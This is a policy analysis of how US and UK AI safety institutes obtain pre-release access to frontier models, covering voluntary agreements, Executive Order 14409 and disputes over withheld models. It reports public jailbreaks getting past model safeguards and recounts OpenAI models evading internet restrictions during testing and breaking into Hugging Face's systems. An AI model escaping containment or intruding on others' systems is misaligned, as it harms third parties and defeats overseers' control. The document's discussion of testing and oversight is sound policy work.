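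Both reports describe the institutes' access only as "a limited period" and don't give the number of days. According to the technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a separate set of tasks, looked for faults that might be limiting the model's performance, and adjusted the prompts and software. They then ran the full tests, reviewed the results, and found a few more bugs to correct. They expected real users, with more time, to find further ways to improve the model's performance and get around its safeguards.

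The institutes wrote of Sonnet, "Evaluations on an updated version of the model may yield different findings." The same technical report dates the model's release to 22 October in one place and 10 October in another, so it is slightly unclear which version they tested. The version of o1 they tested had more obvious faults and struggled to call tools and format its output. The institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but acknowledged that a version better prepared for tool use might have scored higher. They made "no claims about the performance of other versions of o1". To judge what OpenAI's customers could do with the finished product, readers had to guess how much those faults had lowered the scores.

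### What a late finding can change

The most worrying result in the two reports was how often jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, got past Sonnet's safeguards. CAISI used publicly available jailbreaks, which worked in most cases. AISI used public and private jailbreaks and could routinely get around the safeguards it tested.

A developer that learns this a few days before launch can usually make a filter stricter without changing the model, because the filter is a separate program. It can also restrict who may open an account, or postpone the launch. Making the model itself refuse more reliably takes further training. The developer then has to check that the training hasn't damaged anything else, and the new checkpoint won't have been tested by any outsider. So close to launch, the company has probably also promised the model to customers,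 which makes delay expensive.

Some safeguards, such as filtering training data, have to be applied before training starts. In October 2026, AISI published an assessment of filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models, which are AI models for biological research. The method was effective and selective, though its effects might not survive fine-tuning. If a test of the finished model reveals dangerous knowledge, the developer can use the finding to improve the next model's data, but applying the filter to the current model would require a new training run.

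A developer that plans to release a model's weights has even fewer options just before release. Its filters won't cover downloaded copies, so the main decision left is whether to publish at all. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap in British policy, alongside weak controls on internal use and training.

Late tests can still tell governments what to prepare for, and tests after public release examine the product people use. After the Sonnet exercise, the two institutes planned more extensive evaluations of released models and wrote that longer tests and observation under realistic conditions would support firmer conclusions. However, the most accurate test may come too late to inform the decision it was meant for.

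### Controls and tests during development

In its October 2026 paper on best practice, AISI argued for acting earlier, saying that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage frontier systems, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Such risks would have been less pressing when a model under development could only produce text for researchers to read, but developers now test models as agents, sometimes with internet access.

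An incident during internal testing at OpenAI supports the argument. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recount that OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but could not query the model involved. A thorough test just before public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Since OpenAI was still testing the models, even a check before staff first put them to ordinary use might have been too late.

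AISI asks developers to adopt new technical practices and controls for this stage. Its paper follows a commitment by the British prime minister to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. That leaves a lot open. Guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published the same month is more specific about what secure development of AI agents could involve:

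- Give each agent only the access it needs, and limit its network connections to an approved list where possible.
- Look for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model without supervision, and close them off.
- Build ways to stop an agent quickly, and test them before relying on them.
- After an incident, check that the containment works before restarting the agent, and notify the government.

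Under the American guidance, which is also voluntary, developers should expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses in their security. Most of its measures restrict what a model can do during development, so they don't depend on an institute having measured the model's abilities correctly. An institute can still check whether the measures work. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had been attacking frontier companies' internal monitoring systems to find out what those systems miss.

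OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI treats a full safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as something to work towards. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. These are OpenAI's accounts of its own intentions, and an institute would need access to the training environment to check them.

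One objection to earlier testing is that the model will still change. An early checkpoint may be bad at using tools, as the tested version of o1 was, and so appear safer than the final model. It may also misbehave in ways that later training corrects. Testing every checkpoint would take staff time that institutes need for models close to release. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems can change continuously, without the fixed versions that customers expect, and can call on other AI systems that are also changing, so no single audit would capture the combined risk.

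This is a good objection to using early tests to predict how the finished product will behave. It is much weaker when the developer is already using the checkpoint internally, because the unfinished model could itself cause harm, even if it is replaced next month.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to deal with changing checkpoints. A developer would give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, for each checkpoint it wanted to use. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a minimum period had passed, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90. Further training would produce a checkpoint with different weights and a different hash, which would need its own wait. Training could continue during the wait, because banning it would encourage developers to save fewer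 checkpoints for testing. The rule would apply only to model families substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait, which again raises the problem of deciding what counts as a substantial change.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by evaluators inside the company, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. This would suit a model with no fixed versions, though it needs far more access than a short test through an external interface.

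Either approach also requires outsiders to know that a model exists. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators can't reliably find out on their own which systems a company uses internally or what those systems can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models, either publicly or in confidence to regulators. Without this kind of reporting, an institute that relies on voluntary access can ask to test an internal model only after the developer chooses to mention it.

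## Voluntary access in the United States

No federal law requires American developers to let CAISI test their models, so the centre relies on voluntary agreements. Five companies had signed by May 2026. In June, President Trump created a second voluntary arrangement by executive order. It gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role and covers only models with advanced hacking capabilities. Few details of either arrangement are public.

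### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with the institute in August 2024, shortly before the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The main term, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave the institute access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The service notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

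On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not disclose the new terms, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic now share more or less than they did in 2024.

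| Subject | What NIST announced | What the announcement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests before and after public release | How many days CAISI gets before release |
| Version tested | Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards | Which developers do so, and which safeguards they remove |
| Setting | The agreements allow tests in classified environments | How many tests have taken place there |
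| Testers | Staff from across government may take part | Which agencies see a developer's secrets |
| Work so far | More than 40 evaluations, some of models still unreleased | Which models CAISI tested and what it found |
| Consequences | The agreements support "voluntary product improvements" | Whether a developer has to respond to a finding |

The figure of 40 seems to include tests both before and after release, so it doesn't show how many came early enough to affect a launch. The line about safeguards is more useful, because if some developers remove safeguards altogether, CAISI probably gets something close to the helpful-only versions that AISI wants, at least sometimes.

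Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which had alarmed officials a month earlier, probably explains part of the change.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending government computer networks, and only section 3, which sets up the voluntary scheme, deals with access to models. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

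1. The Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. This is a secret set of measurements of how well AI models can hack. They also had to settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War.
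3. The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.
4. Nobody may read the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

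An agency therefore can't cite section 3 as its authority for making a developer wait for permission, but the fourth point limits only section 3. Section 5 leaves intact any power an agency has under another law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Section 5 also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that felt forced to take part couldn't rely on the order in court.

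The order also provides no new funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agencies must pay for the work from existing appropriations, and that the order does not make clear what resources will go toward building the benchmark.

### What the 30 days count down to

The order's Federal Register text lets developers give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before its planned release to "other trusted partners". Press reports, such as *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), often describe this as 30 days before public release. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, read the clause correctly.

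The order's 30-day period counts down to the model's release to selected organisations, which can be months before the public launch. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 September and to the public on 1 November, government access could begin on 2 August, 91 days before the public launch. If the 30 days counted down to the public launch instead, access would begin on 2 October, a month after the banks and utilities had received the model and too late for officials to advise on who should get it first.

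"Up to" makes 30 days the maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still be within the order. The order also doesn't specify how to count the days when a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model straight to the public. The period doesn't guarantee that the government will see a model before the company's own staff start using it.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The cut to 30 days left less time for testing before partners get a model. This matters less for testing before the public launch if the partner stage is long, because officials can keep testing during it.

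### Trusted partners and Project Glasswing

The partner stage resembles Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The aim is to let defenders do this before criminals have an equally capable tool.

Anthropic ran Glasswing itself, but the government soon took an interest in which organisations had access. That spring the White House opposed the company's plan to add another 70. The White House cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both existing users and the government. Under the order, developers that join the framework are supposed to select partners jointly with the government.

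According to the order, the partner stage is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations have small security teams and would gain a lot from automated help, but they may be less able to protect a powerful model from theft.

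There are no public criteria for choosing which organisations get early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible, and proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Early access is worth money to a company whose competitors lack it, so secret selection invites suspicion of favouritism even if officials choose well. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can qualify, which matters to Britain because AISI depends on access to American models.

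### CAISI and the National Security Agency

In May, NIST described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact within the government for testing commercial AI. A month later, the order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models count as covered. The order gives the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, a consulting role in section 3 as a whole, but doesn't name the secretary among the officials who advise on that decision.

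Some officials believe the order gives a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Gizmodo. In June, according to the same account, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. NIST has since announced assessments of Chinese models, so the pause either ended or didn't cover those.

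On paper, the NSA and CAISI have different jobs. The NSA's benchmark tests only hacking and determines which models are covered. CAISI's agreements apply whether or not a model is covered, and its published tests have included biology and machine learning. The two bodies can also share staff and findings. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from several agencies advise on its evaluations, and NSA specialists helped with the hacking tests of o1 in 2024. A developer may still have to deal with two sets of testers in the same few weeks before a launch.

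The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The order refers to the threshold for designating a model and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to each model, or, as the federation reads it, both. Under any of these readings, the order provides for no independent check.

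The director has to consult several other officials, and the developer of a covered model takes on no legal duty, so a mistaken designation does less harm than a mistaken refusal of a licence would. Failing to designate a model that should be covered could be much worse. If the benchmark underrated a model's hacking ability, the government might never ask to see it, and outsiders would have no way to notice the error.

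The federation suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. These centres don't depend on developers for money, because their contracts restrict outside work. The federation accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That addresses the concern about resources better than the one about time, since the whole period may last only 30 days. The centres would also be working for the department that includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they would check than of the developers.

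Tech Policy Press makes a broader comparison with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually review. Officials have a plausible reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer might otherwise aim for a score just below the threshold. But that reason doesn't apply to the procedure, because the government could publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can contest it without disclosing the tests.

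### The unpublished framework

The departments' deadline was 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents. The next day, White House staff went through it with companies. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present, and describes the document as a current draft, so it may not have been entirely final.

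The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order does not require publication. Axios expected the framework to set rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property for the government's access. It also reported that the meetings had touched on open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules.

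Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

The government had early access to some models before the framework existed. Forlini reports that it worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave it access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing the model later that month. The framework may mainly have formalised existing practice.

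### Meta and the September pact

Meta was not part of the agreements CAISI announced in May. In late June, *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described Meta as the only major American developer without a formal agreement and its negotiations with the Commerce Department as tense. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) also called Meta the lone holdout, citing the New York Times.

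Meta has since moved closer to the government. It attended the August meeting, and on 29 September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appeared at the White House with other industry leaders as their companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Neither event amounts to a testing agreement with CAISI.

| Company | Agreement with CAISI | Named at the August meeting | Signed the September pact |
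|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
| Google | May 2026, through Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Yes | No |
| xAI | May 2026 | No | Yes |
| Meta | None by 24 June 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Not among the five announced | Yes | Yes |

The one-page pact has four points. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the signatories promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, enough authority for the staff responsible for stopping models from hacking other systems, outside assessments, and an independent board committee to review internal reports on the controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The text sets no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to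 The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), which lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

As Duball describes them, none of the four points gives CAISI or the NSA access to a model. The outside assessors could be private firms that the developer chooses and pays. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, critically summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The pact could still help an institute indirectly, because a company that monitors its models more closely will have better records to share. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Zuckerberg told reporters the pact was "a start".

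### Whether the scheme is voluntary in name only

The Next Web argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and the 30-day preview together create a de facto gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. The order's text gives this little support, because section 3 contains no penalty for a developer that does not participate. If the scheme is compulsory in practice, the compulsion must come from something other than the order's text.

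Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with strong safeguards, and a restricted version called Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company had to switch the models off for every customer to comply.

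Anthropic and the government disagreed about the reason for the export controls. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, known software flaws, and found that other public models could discover them without bypassing safeguards. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had responded recklessly and had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a second-hand summary of press reports, adds that officials first urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time. If that is accurate, Anthropic had less than a day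 to decide whether to withdraw the model voluntarily.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting security risks and cooperating with the government. This cooperation is hard to call voluntary, because it was a condition of getting a product back on the market.

But Anthropic had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers in the weeks before the launch, and together they spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. The controls were a response to a finding that emerged after release, not a punishment for staying out of a testing scheme. Another developer could conclude that early cooperation doesn't guarantee that a model can stay on sale, or that it may bring an objection to light before the model has customers who would lose access.

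The government could also put pressure on developers through procurement, because it is a large customer as well as a tester. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". That dispute was about military use of a model, not CAISI's access, but it showed that officials were willing to use the government's buying power against a developer.

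In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan to require the Pentagon to test the safety of models for federal, state and local governments. Under such a rule, developers that refused testing would have lost most public-sector business. The order Trump signed four weeks later contains no such requirement.

Meta's case also counts against the claim. The company went at least seven weeks after the May announcement without signing, and the June reports describe lobbying and hard bargaining but no sanction. The administration's stated preferences are further evidence against the claim. At the September event, the vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

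Calling testing "voluntary in name only" is too strong, because a developer can still decline to submit a model to CAISI or the NSA, and one large developer did so for some time. The phrase fits the release of the most capable hacking models better, because the government has shown that it can take one off the market within days of its launch, on evidence it need not publish. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

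### Gaps when developers decline

The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the order could leave gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

Most of the leading American developers have signed agreements with CAISI, so refusal to sign has been less of a problem than it might have been. Developers have some reason to sign, since the service notes that participants may get closer collaboration on security with defence and civilian agencies, though they may also face more probing questions about their training data and their own tests. However, a company that has signed can still be slow to tell CAISI about a particular model, and nothing in the public terms shows that CAISI would find out.

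The criteria are deliberately narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The gap is smaller for the five companies that have agreements with CAISI, which can look for biological risks under those agreements. A developer without one could follow the order fully without the government ever testing its model's knowledge of biology.

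Thirty days would be enough for most of the testing that AISI describes, if the testers had prepared beforehand and the model worked when they received it. Ten days would cover the automated tests and perhaps some manual work. The developer currently decides how much of the 30 days to offer. Congress could set a minimum period by law, and some members have proposed making pre-release testing compulsory.

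## Access in Britain and through the international network of institutes

British law gives AISI no more power over developers than American law gives CAISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, which puts them beyond Britain's jurisdiction. According to its November 2026 report, voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Even so, AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

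### The pledges at Bletchley Park and Seoul

AISI's access began as a political promise. In November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, a group of governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The plan was not a contract, and it did not specify which models companies would share, how early, or with which safeguards removed.

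A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more detailed promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they agreed to assess severe risks, decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and publish their methods. The commitment on outside testing was weak, since companies only had to consider evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators or their home governments. Most of the companies AISI cared about were American, so they could keep the commitments without ever giving AISI access to a model.

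By then there were doubts about whether companies were keeping the Bletchley promise either. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet given AISI access before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. AISI had said in February that its pre-deployment testing was under way. Both accounts could be true if AISI had early access to only one or two models. AISI's first published results did not settle the matter because, according to its *Fourth progress report*, they came from publicly available models.

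In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee responded to the reports by asking the next government to name any developer that had refused access in breach of the Bletchley agreement. It also advised ministers more generally to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed, according to Professional Security. The British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that autumn, so at least two of the developers were cooperating by then.

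### Partnerships with developers

AISI has since relied on relationships with individual companies for access. Some agreements are mainly about research, and others have little to do with testing. In February 2025, for example, the British government agreed with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services and scientific research. Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025) reported that the deal was not exclusive and that ministers wanted similar ones with other AI companies. The deal made the government a possible customer of a company whose models it also tests.

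Later agreements dealt more directly with safety. In September 2025, UK AISI described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. That December, it signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which said it would share proprietary models, data and ideas. Google DeepMind also planned joint research on monitoring models' reasoning and on how AI affects people's wellbeing.

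Microsoft followed in May 2026, on the day CAISI announced new agreements. According to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, the company and AISI will study ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. The article reports that Google and xAI had also agreed to give models to both institutes, but it describes only Microsoft's terms with AISI.

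Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. His list did not include Meta or xAI. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds had complained in the Commons in May that AISI's pre-release work did not prevent xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. AISI had no power to block the model's release, whether or not it had seen the model beforehand.

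AISI's relationship with Anthropic had been unusually close. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to the company's Mythos models. But Anthropic was losing control over who could use them. When the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, White House officials signalled "zero chance" of a British exemption, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026). A month later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

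### The models withheld in autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved organisations only. On 9 September the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it for testing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) adds that similar American organisations got access, and that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

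Anthropic said in its launch post that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. In response to the news, the Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes both statements, neither of which identifies who decided to leave AISI out.

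Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would discuss the request with reporters who asked about it, and the White House did not respond to them.

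The request almost certainly happened, since officials in both governments described it. Its date and wording are not public. Only the unnamed American official gave a reason for it, saying that Washington wanted to secure American systems before allies received the models and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

If so, the policy had previously left room for British tests. Koopman (2026) reports in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Astra came out on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1. A rule that American agencies go first need not exclude AISI if they finish early enough. But a developer that gives its own government the 30 days mentioned in Executive Order 14409, or fewer, may have no time left for a second institute to test the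 model before launch.

De Zoete also acknowledged that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, but said it had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". The evidence is weaker for the three models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September.

| Model | Release | Did AISI test it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected US organisations | No | AISI's director |
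| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | AISI's director |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Not established | Press accounts of the White House request |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not established | Press accounts of the White House request |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | AISI's published results |

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats the September launches as covered by the request and counts Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had kept from AISI in a month. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. Politico published the story two days after all three models launched, so if AISI missed them, it lost the chance to test them before launch and perhaps access to versions with fewer safeguards. It could still test the finished products as a customer. Losing access to Mythos 5.1 was more serious because that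 model never went on general sale. AISI's list of publications up to late October includes no evaluation of it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes and that AISI could again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico had not named Google DeepMind, so either the original request was broader than Politico reported or the new permission covered all three companies. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

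Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The September reports describe a request rather than an order, and none gives its date. Anthropic's explanation makes American influence on the decision likely, but the company may have been responding to the request, to the earlier export controls or to the terms of its restricted launch.

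Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. When the Telegraph published its story, AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for the 40 days since the model's launch. The best public evidence that access resumed is AISI's test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The test confirms that Anthropic cooperated but doesn't show whether American agencies still had to finish first.

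### The argument over a legal footing

Labour had talked about legislation before the dispute. According to ControlAI, which campaigns for AISI to become a regulator, Peter Kyle said as technology secretary that Labour would work to make companies' commitments mandatory. ControlAI also says that the government, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan (a review it published in January 2025), promised AISI a statutory role. The Tony Blair Institute described a frontier AI bill that ministers were drafting, but the government had not introduced one by early December 2026.

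In August 2026, Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). His main evidence was that the leading developers were already sharing their models. eWEEK raises the question of whether compulsory tests would cover only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection. A law that covered only the model could miss much of the danger, since some of the agents in AISI's July tests had used internet access to reach real people and systems.

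Another defence of the existing arrangement is that AISI does a different job from regulators. A minister told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in evidence published by Parliament, that AISI gives them a deeper understanding of models before deployment and works with Ofcom, the communications regulator. Companies might be more guarded with AISI's staff if it became a regulator. That is a reason not to give AISI power to punish companies, but Parliament could require access without doing so.

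Pressure on the government grew in September:

- On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The question is in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).
- On 7 September, speakers at an event in Parliament called for AISI to have a statutory footing and for advanced AI to need a licence, as Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reported.
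- On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill.

The last of these, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), came closest to a formal demand for legislation, but AISI's access was not its main concern. Its examples of harm include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and unfair discipline at work. The committee objected that developers could pass liability to the organisations using their systems. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). A bill along those lines could include a power to demand unreleased models, but it could achieve most of what the committee wanted without that power.

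On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he prepared amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches. Butcher says these rules would apply to companies that run critical national infrastructure, so AISI would get information about attacks but no right to test models.

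The business committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on 13 October and asked how they work with AISI. AISI appeared later the same day, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In its report the following month, the committee called for legislation as part of a larger programme that included an international convention on AI safety.

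Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). He told the UN that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards. On 30 November he then proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

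The September dispute supports both sides of this argument. It showed that goodwill can disappear at short notice, which is the main reason for wanting a law. But the reported obstacle was the American government, and a British law would have left Anthropic with contradictory demands from two governments. In June it had switched off two models for every customer to comply with an American directive, so it would probably have obeyed the American government again. A British law would be more useful against a developer that was merely reluctant, especially one that wanted to sell its model in Britain. International principles could help with conflicts between governments, but only if the United States accepted them, and Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

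### The case for relying less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on its privileged access and should do more work that doesn't depend on it. They propose that AISI support Britain's assurance industry, the private firms that check AI systems for customers. AISI could help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service could then certify the firms that met them.

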